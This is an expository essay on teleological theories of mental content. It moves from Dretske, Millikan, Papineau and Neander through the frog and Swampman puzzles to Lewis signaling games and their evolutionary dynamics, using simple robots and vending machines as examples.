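# Teleology and the origin of semantic content in artificial agents

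## What it takes for an internal state to mean something

Semantic content is what a thought, a signal or some other state is about, or what it represents as being so. The belief that spring is coming has content, but most physical things, such as puddles, have none as far as anyone knows. Brains and circuits are physical things too, so it is puzzling how their states can be about anything. Since the 1980s, one family of answers has drawn on teleology, which explains things by what they are for. On these views, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because of a history of natural selection or learning. If that works, it explains how meaning could begin in a world, or in a machine, that had none. Critics reply that these explanations work only if they assume a purpose at some point, and that purposes are no easier to explain than meanings.

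The problem arises even in a very simple robot with two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. The wires cross, so the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left. A lamp on the right makes the left wheel turn faster, and the robot turns toward the lamp. If the wires were uncrossed, it would turn away. Light on the right raises V, the voltage in the wire from the right-hand sensor. Does that make V about light?

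The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions. The first is whether V has any content at all or is only a link in a chain of causes, like the tension in a bicycle chain. The second is which content it has, if it has any: light, lamps, warmth, or some event in the sensor. Suppose the builder hung a lamp over the charging station so that the robot would find its way back, but the robot drives into a patch of sunlight and stays there until its battery dies. The wiring is equally consistent with V meaning "light over there", which would make V correct, and "charger over there", which would make it wrong.

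People assess beliefs as true or false, perceptions as accurate or illusory, and desires as satisfied or not. These assessments depend on both the state's content and how the world is. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. Many philosophers therefore regard the capacity for misrepresentation, or being wrong about the thing represented, as essential to representation. If they are right, an adequate account of content must allow for error.

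### Why correlation is not enough

The natural first idea is that a state is about whatever causes it. This improves on the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. The philosopher Dennis Stampe made this point in 1977 with a photograph of one of two identical twins. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells the example. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a picture of Judy because she played a part in producing it. Many other effects also indicate their causes. For example, the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree, smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spots means measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning.

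Natural meaning, the kind smoke has when it means fire, cannot be false. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen has measles", however, means the same thing even when she is well. Thoughts can also be false and keep their meaning, so they must have more than natural meaning.

The problem is clearest in the crude causal theory, which holds that a state R represents that an F is present if and only if R is always caused by the presence of an F. If Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms on seeing cats, the theory can't count this as a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, foxes are now among the belief's causes, so its content must have been something like "a cat or a small fox" all along, which makes the belief true. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error. Jerry Fodor, who pressed the point in the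 1980s, called this the disjunction problem because the resulting content contains an "or".

Replacing "always" with "usually" does not help much. It does leave room for exceptions, but correlation then favors the wrong content. Whatever the state and whatever the animals, the probability that a cat or a fox is there, given R, is at least as high as the probability that a cat is there:

P(cat or fox | R) ≥ P(cat | R).

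So if a state's content were whatever it correlates with best, the content would be the disjunction whenever mistakes occur. The robot's V likewise correlates better with "lamp or sunlight" than with "lamp", and better still with a list that includes camera flashes and sensor faults.

In Fred Dretske's later formulation, an event of type R indicates a condition C if C in fact obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. Dretske accepted that this makes misindication impossible, since R cannot indicate C when C is absent. Representations can be wrong, so indication could be only one ingredient of representation.

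Another repair identifies a state's content with whatever causes it in normal conditions, and treats mistakes as what happens in other conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, and a sober person in good light and at a sensible distance does not mistake foxes for dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the objections to this proposal, several of them from Fodor. Even in perfect light, a dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, and that image causes the state as reliably as the dog does, so the proposal doesn't explain why the state is about the dog rather than the image. If only dogs in good light count, perhaps the content is "dog in good light". Even if the state means "dog" at noon, the proposal gives no reason why it should still mean "dog" at dusk, when the mistakes happen. And if normal conditions are simply those in which the state comes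 out true, the explanation is circular, because a state must already have content to be true.

Another way to explain how a state can be wrong is to appeal to its function. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a summary of Dretske's view, gives the example of a state whose function is to indicate that it is dark, and which therefore has the content "it's dark". A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, so the state can still mean "it's dark" when it is light. This account of content therefore depends on an explanation of where the state's function comes from.

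### Original and derived content

The standard that makes the sunny patch an error for the robot seems to come from the builder, who wanted a machine that returns to its charger. Derived content is content that a thing has only because someone interprets it or intends it a certain way. For example, "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop by convention. Thoughts do not appear to work like this, since a person can think about a percentage without any convention about what the thought stands for. If so, thoughts have original content, which a state has independently of any interpreter, and this is the kind of content whose origin needs explaining.

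Daniel Dennett (1988) tests the distinction on machines in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. He begins with an encyclopedia, which is about thousands of things but only as a tool for its readers. Storing the text in a computer that answers typed questions changes nothing important. If a computer is given the goal of winning at chess, some of its states seem to be about positions on the board, but that goal still comes from people. Dennett's main example is a soft-drink machine with a device that accepts American quarters. The device enters a state Q when a quarter goes in, but it also enters Q when a good enough slug goes in, which we call a mistake. Dennett argues that only the intentions of the people who make, own and use the device make it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

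If the device is moved to Panama, it will accept quarter-balboas minted from 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock as American quarters and standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. The device behaves exactly as before, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a quarter is an error. So two physically identical devices can differ in which of their states are errors. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Dennett adds that the status of the first acceptance depends on how the device came to be there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts counts as a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will once someone notices that the device is useful and puts it to work.

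Dennett reports that Fodor, Dretske and John Searle would agree with him about vending machines but deny that the lesson applies to people. They would hold that there is always a fact about what a person's thought really means, and that this fact does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Dennett thinks people are fancier devices of the same kind and that nothing has original content in so strong a sense. On either view, the example makes what counts as an error depend on why the device is where it is, rather than on its present wiring. But in Panama, a person with a business to run literally selects the device, and the purpose is that person's. It is a further claim that selection without a selector can also confer a function.

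Some accounts require much less for original content. *Dretske's Compass*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reconstructs an argument that even a compass has it. A compass indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even if the bears happen to live in that direction. What it indicates is therefore already fairly specific, whether or not anyone looks at the needle. But this is still only indication, which is independent of interpreters, as original content must be, but leaves no room for error.

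### Two analyses of function

Biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, although talk of purpose in nature has a poor reputation. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed the common objections in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats them: such talk seems to posit a special life force, to let future outcomes cause present traits, to conflict with mechanical explanation, and to attribute mental activity to things without minds. Two analyses, from 1973 and 1975, are the standard attempts to explain what a claim like the one about the heart could mean without a designer.

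Larry Wright's account of function came first, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with decisively reorienting the debate. For Wright, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not why they are there, so the noise is not a function. Natural selection explains how hearts can be there because of what they do, without causation running backward in time. Earlier hearts pumped blood, the animals that had them survived and bred, and their descendants have hearts. Later philosophers included this history in the definition of function. On their definition, a trait's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why the trait was kept or copied.

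Damage does not remove this kind of function. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. The gland is therefore failing, though only in a modest sense. Defenders of the approach insist that such norms are descriptive, like statistical norms, and imply nothing about what ought to happen.

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argues against Wright that functions don't explain why a thing is there, except where someone put it there on purpose. A stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged upright in a mosaic of the zodiac might serve the local people as a sundial for centuries, but it isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins's biological example is the contractile vacuole, an organelle that expels excess water from single-celled animals in fresh water. Marine species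 have one too, although their problem is losing water. An organism has a vacuole because it inherits a genetic plan that specifies one, and mutation alters such plans regardless of what the altered part will do. Selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set" of plans.

Cummins is right that an animal's success doesn't change its own genes. But selection does eliminate some genetic plans and leave others, and philosophers who follow Wright need only this for their main claim. They want to explain why a trait persists in a population, which depends on which plans remain and why. They disagree about whether selection also helps explain how the trait first arose.

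On Cummins's view, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. On an assembly line, each station performs a simple task, and the tasks done in the right order produce a finished product. A station's function is whatever we cite about it to explain how the line makes that product. In general, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to ψ, if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ. For example, φ might be pumping and ψ might be transporting oxygen, food and wastes. This kind of function, called a causal-role function, depends on what a part contributes now, regardless of its history. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly.

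One could also analyze the body's capacity to make circulatory noise, and the heart would then function as a noise-maker. Cummins replies that such an analysis is nearly pointless, because the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole and their organization explains little. An analysis is useful when it shows how simple parts, suitably organized, produce a sophisticated capacity. Cummins concedes that this usefulness is a matter of degree.

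The two analyses treat failure differently, which matters for a theory of content. On the selected-effect account, a heart with a hole in its septum, too weak to circulate enough blood to sustain life, has a function it cannot perform. On Cummins's account it lacks the function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cummins explicitly rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. If content is built from causal-role functions alone, a detector too damaged to detect anything no longer has the function of detecting, so its faulty states don't count as failures to perform that function. This is the main reason theories of content usually appeal to history. The drawback is that a machine with no history has no selected-effect functions, however well it works. The crossed wire in the robot, by contrast, has the causal-role function of steering from the moment the power comes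 on, and would have it even if the parts had fallen together by chance.

### Three meanings of "without prior goals"

The history could be one of evolution or learning. Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that their offspring inherit the variations, and that the variations affect how many offspring the organisms leave. Under these conditions, advantageous variants tend to become more common, without choice or foresight. The simplest learning rule is Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together: Δw = η · x · y, where Δw is the change in the connection's weight, η is the learning rate, x is the input activity and y is the output activity.

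A goal here is an outcome that counts as success for a system, whether or not the system represents it. The claim that both processes start without goals could mean at least three different things.

One possible reading of this condition is that no designer intended the state to stand for anything. A bacterium's internal states meet it, but those of the light-seeking robot do not. Artificial evolution is harder to classify. If a programmer lets thousands of simulated robots breed and keeps the ones that reach the lamp, nobody designed the winner's wiring, but somebody wrote the fitness function, the measure that determines which robots reproduce.

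One might instead mean that the agent has no desires or aims of its own. This matters for a different reason, because desires already have content and so cannot explain the first contents. The robot has no desires, so it passes, but it might fail if "aim" is understood more broadly. Norbert Wiener and colleagues argued in 1943 that purpose in both animals and machines is just control by negative feedback, in which a deviation's effects cause its correction. A robot that turns until both sensors receive equal light has a purpose in that sense, even though it does not represent the lamp as something to be wanted.

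The most demanding reading is that there is no standard by which the state or the system can go right or wrong. Misrepresentation is a way of going wrong, so a process that ends with states capable of misrepresenting must also end with such a standard. The most anyone can claim is that the standard was absent at the start and that the process created it.

Natural selection meets the condition about designers and can meet the one about desires. Whether it starts without any standard of success depends on whether leaving more descendants is already a kind of success or only a difference in numbers, and people who agree about the biology disagree about that. Hebb's rule seems to be a clearer case of starting without such a standard, since its formula has no term for whether the output benefited the system. But for the same reason, it is hard to see how the rule alone could make a state wrong.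 If a sensor and a motor fire together by coincidence, the connection between them grows just as it would if a lamp had been there.

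## Content from natural selection and learning: the theories of 1984 to 1996

In natural selection, unlike under Hebb's rule, a trait's effects help determine whether it lasts. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from functions, builds on this difference. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* recounts that these theories emerged in the mid-1980s, beginning with 1984 works by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau.

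### How a correlation becomes a meaning

A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Suppose the habit began by accident, when some beavers slapped the water if startled and others happened to dive at the noise. The slaps correlated loosely with danger, and also with floating logs and gusts of wind. Beavers that dived wasted a little energy when there was no danger, but when there was, they tended to escape and raise young with the same habits. After many generations, nearly all beavers slap and dive.

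Any good explanation of this outcome has to mention that slaps sometimes coincided with danger, but it can leave out the logs, because diving away from a log never helped a beaver survive. On a teleosemantic theory, that is why the slap means danger. If a beaver slaps at a log today, the slap still means danger, but it is false.

Papineau (2016) states the reasoning in general form in *Teleosemantics*. A consumer mechanism responds to a state R with behavior B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E. The producer mechanism has the function of making R when C holds, because this enables the consumer to achieve E. R therefore represents C. For the beavers, R is the slap, B is diving, E is survival and C is danger. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls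 its muscles.

On this account, R need not represent what it correlates with best. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes, without vouching for the biology, that clouds and airplanes prompt most of the eagle calls. If a needless glance reduces fitness by one unit and a timely one prevents a loss of a hundred, heeding the call increases fitness on average as long as more than about one call in a hundred is true. The call still means "eagle", because only the true calls help to explain why monkeys give it and heed it. Papineau compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

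The content in Papineau's theory is also meant to be original. Papineau accepts that a state's meaning depends on how a consumer interprets it, but takes interpreting to be acting in a way that suits some condition. A monkey that looks up when it hears the call is treating the call as a sign of an eagle. It doesn't need an earlier thought about eagles to do this, so the regress of interpreters stops.

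### Millikan and Papineau: content from use

Millikan makes the idea more exact with a technical sense of "Normal", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A condition is Normal if it held on the past occasions when consumers of a certain kind did whatever led to their survival or spread, and if it helps to explain that success. A Normal condition need not be common. A representation's content is the condition it must match for the consumer to perform its function in the Normal way.

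The matching follows a rule that covers a whole set of representations. A slap at a particular place and time maps onto danger at that place and time. A honeybee's waggle dance maps onto nectar at a distance and in a direction that vary with the length and direction of the run. Changing the dance changes the location that would make it true, so even a dance no bee has performed before has definite content.

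Bees also need oxygen and gravity to find nectar, but it would be absurd to say that every dance is partly about the air. Several interpreters of Millikan therefore limit a representation's content to conditions that the consumer needs, and that Normally obtain, only when the representation is present. This excludes oxygen, which is there whether or not a bee dances.

Papineau's own theory, set out in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), starts with desires. It holds that a desire's content is the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing. A belief has no characteristic result of its own. Its purpose is to steer action so that desires are satisfied, and its truth condition is the circumstance in which the actions it prompts will satisfy them. Someone who wants food and walks to the fridge acts on a belief that there is food in the fridge, because the walk would satisfy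 the desire if there were food there.

Some beliefs seem to be useful precisely when they are false. Natural selection may have disposed people facing an unavoidable fight to believe that they will come through unhurt, because those who believe this don't flinch. Papineau replies that such a belief has a special purpose in addition to its normal one, which is to satisfy desires. If a coward who wants above all to stay unhurt fights because of this belief and is wounded, his desire is not satisfied, so the normal purpose still requires the belief to be true. This reply depends on a principled distinction between normal and special purposes. Papineau bases the distinction on human decision-making, in which people choose the action that their beliefs indicate will satisfy their desires, not the one that will leave the most descendants.

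Novel desires are harder for the theory to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John's desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which can hardly have a history of selection. Papineau could say that simpler desires and beliefs give content to their component concepts, and that people then recombine those concepts to form new desires, but nobody has worked out this answer in detail.

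### Neander: content from causes

For Millikan and Papineau, content depends mainly on what a state leads to. Karen Neander, who defended a rival view from the 1990s and stated it in full in 2017, argued that content depends on what causes the state. A visual system can have the function of going into a certain state, RED, in response to red things. On her view, RED represents red because the system has this function.

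Light reflected from a red apple also causes RED, so Neander has to explain why the state isn't about the light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the analysis, a sensory state R has the content C, and not some nearer cause P, on two conditions:

1. Selection favored the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favored producing R in response to P, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

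The visual system responds to apples by responding to light, not the other way around, and this asymmetry makes the apple's color the content.

A story that the philosopher Paul Pietroski published in 1992 shows how the two approaches differ. The kimu are color-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf, while on Neander's it means red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognize a snorf if they saw one.

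Millikan accepts the odd result and argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly think "food this way", since it can't see that something is nutritious. This is a real limit on causal theories. Tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow, for example, and Neander offers her causal analysis only for sensory states. But the kimu also show that a theory based on benefits can assign a content far removed from anything the animal can detect.

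### Dretske: content from learning

Fred Dretske's theory starts from indication, which allows for error only once a function is added. In 1986 Dretske looked for a natural case of error in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held overhead leads them up to their death. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which the magnets still did. The bacteria's history doesn't favor either description, because they found the sediment by following the field.

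Adding a second sense, such as one for light, would not settle what the state represents, because its function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore proposed that a creature can represent a thing itself only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, since there is then no fixed list of nearer causes for the state to be about. Critics dispute whether this works, and the proposal seems to rule out error in innate perception. By *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement, but the book gives learning another role.

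Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause because it set the process going, but it does not explain why the thermostat is wired to the garage door and not to the furnace. The owner may have wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. The reason for the wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why a trigger of this kind has this effect. In Dretske's own example, from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

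A person chose to connect the thermostat's strip because of what it indicates. Dretske claims that learning can make this kind of connection without a person who understands it. Suppose a light goes on in a rat's cage, and some state C in the rat's brain indicates this. At first C has no influence on the rat's paws. Then the rat happens to press a lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing brings food only if the light is on, so over many trials C comes to cause M, the pressing movement. States that indicate other things don't gain that control. C has become a cause of M because it indicates the light, and for Dretske this gives it the function of indicating the light. C now represents that the light is on, and will misrepresent if a fault in the rat's eye triggers it in the dark.

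Evolution can produce similar wiring, but Dretske denied that it gives an individual its own reasons. A moth dives when it hears a bat because its genes built it to do so. Its ancestors' success explains why moths with these genes are common, but not why this moth's nerves connect as they do. As Cummins pointed out, selection removes some genetic plans from the set without altering any of them. In the rat, by contrast, what C indicated during the animal's own past does explain why C now moves its paw. The moth's inner state may well have a function and a content, but the content does not help explain why the moth dives.

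Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that even in the rat, C's content can't explain why C controls the paw, because C represents the light only once its indicating the light has given it that control. Ludwig adds that most beliefs have no characteristic movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want, so it is unclear which movement the belief could have gained control of.

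Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's sketch fits what neurobiologists knew about conditioning but is a poor model of human thought. They suggest that it describes a kind of representation worth studying in animals for its own sake. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails in ways that point toward a better theory. Ludwig's timing objection is the most damaging to Dretske's main project of showing that reasons explain behavior, but it does much less harm to the idea that learning gives C its content.

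### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

The test case for all these theories is a frog that shoots out its tongue at passing insects. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) describes an idealized version of the process that made this behavior successful. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with a state X, whose features depend on the image's position and speed. X makes the frog turn its head and eject its tongue, which intercepts the speck. The frog swallows the speck, which is an insect, and digests it. The frog then lives another day and has a better chance of breeding.

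Every step in this process helps to explain why frogs have the mechanism, and the theories differ over which step determines what X means. On Millikan's account, the consumer is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. It does that in the Normal way only when X coincides with food, so X means that there is food at a certain place and time, and a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has made a mistake. On Neander's account, X means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value and selection can't have favored a sensitivity that no frog had. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so X is correct. Error is still possible on this account, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs.

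Dretske's 1986 test doesn't settle what X represents if the frog has only one way of detecting prey, because X then indicates the insect by indicating something nearer, such as the image on the retina. On his 1988 theory, the frog in any case has no reason of its own for an innate strike. Papineau thought in 1998 that the states of creatures without beliefs and desires might have no determinate content, but he abandoned this view in 2016. On his 2016 view, X represents whatever ensures that the whole system achieves its specific function, which is the most immediate effect that the system has the purpose of producing. If that effect is getting food into the frog, X represents food.

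Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that function alone cannot decide among such answers. Suppose that the flies in the frog's pond are the only small, dark moving things there, and that all of them fit that description. Snapping at flies is then exactly as adaptive as snapping at small, dark moving things. If the content depends on which description of the function we prefer, it isn't a natural fact about the frog, and the account again depends on an interpreter. Defenders appeal to selection for a property, which means that a trait is selected because of that property and not because of others that merely accompany it. Fodor later denied that natural selection can be sensitive to this distinction at all.

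Even if it can, some of the difficulty remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Neander's in which a change in the shape of antelopes' hemoglobin improves their uptake of oxygen. This lets them graze on higher ground, where richer pasture improves their health and chances of breeding. Selection favored the change for all of these effects, each of which led to the next. In the same way, selection favored the frog's detector both for responding to specks and for thereby getting food. Both properties are causes of the detector's selection, so a test that separates causes from accompaniments won't choose between them.

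Millikan's answer may also make content too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so X might mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking something so specific only if the signals reaching it carried information about infections and crows, which they don't. The reply seems right about the frog, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect. That dependence was not clearly part of Millikan's original theory, and it moves the theory closer to Neander's.

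Others have tried to combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that X means "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez holds that it refers to the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, so it means something like "fly". In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that the existing accounts all fail and offers a version of teleosemantics based on explanation. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte objects that philosophers have relied too much on intuition and proposes asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of frog behavior. That is a better test than intuition, and it seems to favor Neander. Mainstream theories of vision hold that animals represent the surface features of objects before any deeper properties, whereas Millikan's theory can imply that a simple animal represents only the deeper ones.

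Bergman questions whether X needs a single content and proposes that it has several at once, each with its own standard of correctness. A pellet satisfies "there is a speck" but not "there is an insect", so X is correct in one respect and incorrect in another. The frog's history still limits which contents X can have, since nothing in it would give X the content "no insect is here". The difficulty is that correctness becomes a matter of degree, while truth is usually all or nothing. Bergman suggests that the correctness of a simple state may not be the same as truth.

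The proposal is plausible for frogs but would be alarming for people, because a person's belief that a fly is in the room seems to differ from a belief that a speck is. Bergman has argued elsewhere that human beliefs have definite contents because of how they figure in inference. Stranger candidates are harder to exclude. The frog's past successes all fit the content "insect", but they fit "insect before next Tuesday, or pellet after that" equally well. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists can simply assume that some resemblances are natural and others are not, since many areas of philosophy need that distinction. The puzzle resembles one that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, about what makes it true that a person who has only ever added small numbers means addition and not some rule that diverges from it later. Papic's doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* (2025), takes up Kripke's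 challenge to contemporary theories of content, and *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025) connects teleosemantics with W. V. Quine's earlier doubts about fixed meanings. No solution has won general agreement.

### Swampman

A more basic objection concerns creatures with no history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that an accidental collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks so much like Davidson that Davidson's friends notice no difference, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. None of his parts has a selected-effect function, so the standard teleosemantic theories imply that none of his states has content. On these theories, he has no thoughts about philosophy and doesn't even see the people he greets. Many people find this unbelievable. Davidson raised the case against his own theory of content, which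 was historical but not teleological.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no beliefs. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O, but such water is impossible if water is H2O. Likewise, Swampman is possible, but a Swampman with beliefs may only seem possible. Neander adds that everything in nature so intricately organized has come from a design process, even if a blind one, so people attribute functions to such things out of habit, and the habit fails in this one seemingly impossible case. Papineau conceded in 1993 that the result counts against the theory, but argued that a theory that reduces content to something more basic may overturn some everyday judgments if it agrees with most of them.

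Consciousness makes the result harder to accept. Many philosophers hold that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has experiences, and if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Defenders of the result must deny either that experience depends only on present physical state or that experience always has content.

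Papineau later gave a different response: Swampman might have beliefs, but this would not refute teleosemantics, because the theory is about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics such as Peter Schulte reply that if a theory says what content consists in, it can't allow even the possibility of content without that thing. This objection seems fair. If Swampman could have beliefs without any history, something other than history must be enough for belief, and that would need explaining.

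Some theorists therefore drop the requirement that a trait's function depend on its history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing X if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's objective goals, such as survival and reproduction. Swampman's heart qualifies as having a function much more readily under these definitions, but they define function in terms of fitness or goals, whereas the historical theories had tried to explain such notions by past selection.

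There are also intermediate positions. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states can come to have content, but also that content requires structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Nicholas Shea (2018) counts an individual's own survival as relevant history, alongside selection and learning. On this kind of view, Swampman starts without content and acquires it as his inner states help keep him alive. This is less shocking than a lifetime without thoughts, but it still implies that his first words mean nothing.

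### A standard that nobody set

Dretske compared explaining thought to writing a recipe for candy, which can't list candy as an ingredient. The course notes *Robot Intentionality III* quote the conclusion that a recipe for thought cannot include anyone's interpretations, including other people's. The accounts of the beavers and the frog assume no earlier thought or desire. No one intended the slap to mean danger, and the frog need not want anything for X to be about food.

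Learning is a less clear case. The rat's brain comes to connect the light with the lever only because food counts as a reward. Ludwig explains that Dretske identifies a basic desire for food with the rat's tendency to form such connections when food results. This avoids assuming that the rat already has a thought about food, but the tendency must exist before the learning starts. Learning therefore creates a standard for C by relying on another standard, for what counts as success. Natural selection presumably supplied this other standard, because rats that found food rewarding left more young.

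Teleosemanticists say that natural selection itself does not rely on anything earlier. Papineau attributes the fit between beliefs and desires to blind selection, not to a conscious designer. By a thing's purpose he means only its selected-effect function, and he invites readers who dislike the word "purpose" to speak of selection instead. The standard for correct representation is supposed to remain after this substitution. Bergman reduces it to resembling past successes in the respects that explain them. A frog that swallows a pellet fails this standard because its situation differs from those in which its ancestors fed in the one respect that kept them alive.

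## Signals that acquire meaning in evolving populations, 1969 to 2010

The account of the beavers assumes that slapping and diving would spread once they happened to fit together. This isn't obvious, because a slap achieves nothing unless other beavers dive, and diving at slaps wastes energy unless the slaps tend to coincide with danger. From the 1990s, philosophers and mathematicians worked out when such pairs of habits spread. They used a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals can acquire conventional meanings among players who have no prior language for agreeing on them.

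### Lewis's signaling game

*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) sets out the game in its simplest form. Chance selects one of N states of the world. A sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses that act, and 0 otherwise.

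For example, suppose a monkey on watch sees a leopard half the time and an eagle the other half, and gives either call A or call B. A second monkey hears the call but can't see the predator. It can climb a tree, which is right for leopards, or hide in a bush, which is right for eagles. Each monkey has four possible strategies, and the table gives the average payoff, which is always the same for both.

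| Sender's strategy | Receiver climbs on A, hides on B | Receiver hides on A, climbs on B | Receiver always climbs | Receiver always hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for leopard, B for eagle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B for leopard, A for eagle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations always succeed, and Lewis called them signaling systems. If only one player departs from a signaling system, that player does worse. Both systems have the same payoff, so nothing about the calls or the predators makes A a better call for leopards than B. The meaning is conventional in this sense. In pooling combinations, the sender makes the same call whatever it sees, and the receiver does the same thing whatever it hears. These combinations succeed half the time by luck, and if only one player departs from one, that player gains nothing.

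Lewis's players are rational, and their expectations about one another are common knowledge. This is a drawback in an account of where content comes from, because expectations already have content. Brian Skyrms removed both assumptions in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). His agents inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, and successful strategies leave more copies. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, argues that this approach also explains simple communication better than rational choice does.

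### When signaling evolves

The standard model of such a process is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of senders who use strategy i, Wᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current receivers, and W̄ is the average payoff of all senders. A corresponding equation describes the receivers.

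The payoff table shows how a population can settle on one of two equally good codes. Let p be the share of receivers who climb on A and hide on B, and let q be the share who do the reverse. A sender who calls A for leopards averages ½ + ½(p − q), one who calls B for leopards averages ½ − ½(p − q), and one who always makes the same call averages ½. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, these payoffs are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.5, so calling A for leopards becomes more common. Once senders with this code outnumber those with the opposite one, receivers who climb on A do better too, so a small accidental surplus grows until nearly everyone uses the same code.

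With two equally likely states, the population evolves to a signaling system from almost every starting point. Huttegger and colleagues show that the average payoff rises along every path the population can take, so the population can't cycle and must come to rest. Every resting point except the two signaling systems is unstable. In a pooling population, for instance, a few senders and receivers who share a code earn ½ against the others but 1 against each other, so they spread.

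In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", an old term for a probability so high that nobody could tell it from certainty. He took this back in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of his 2010 book *Signals*, writing "I was wrong".

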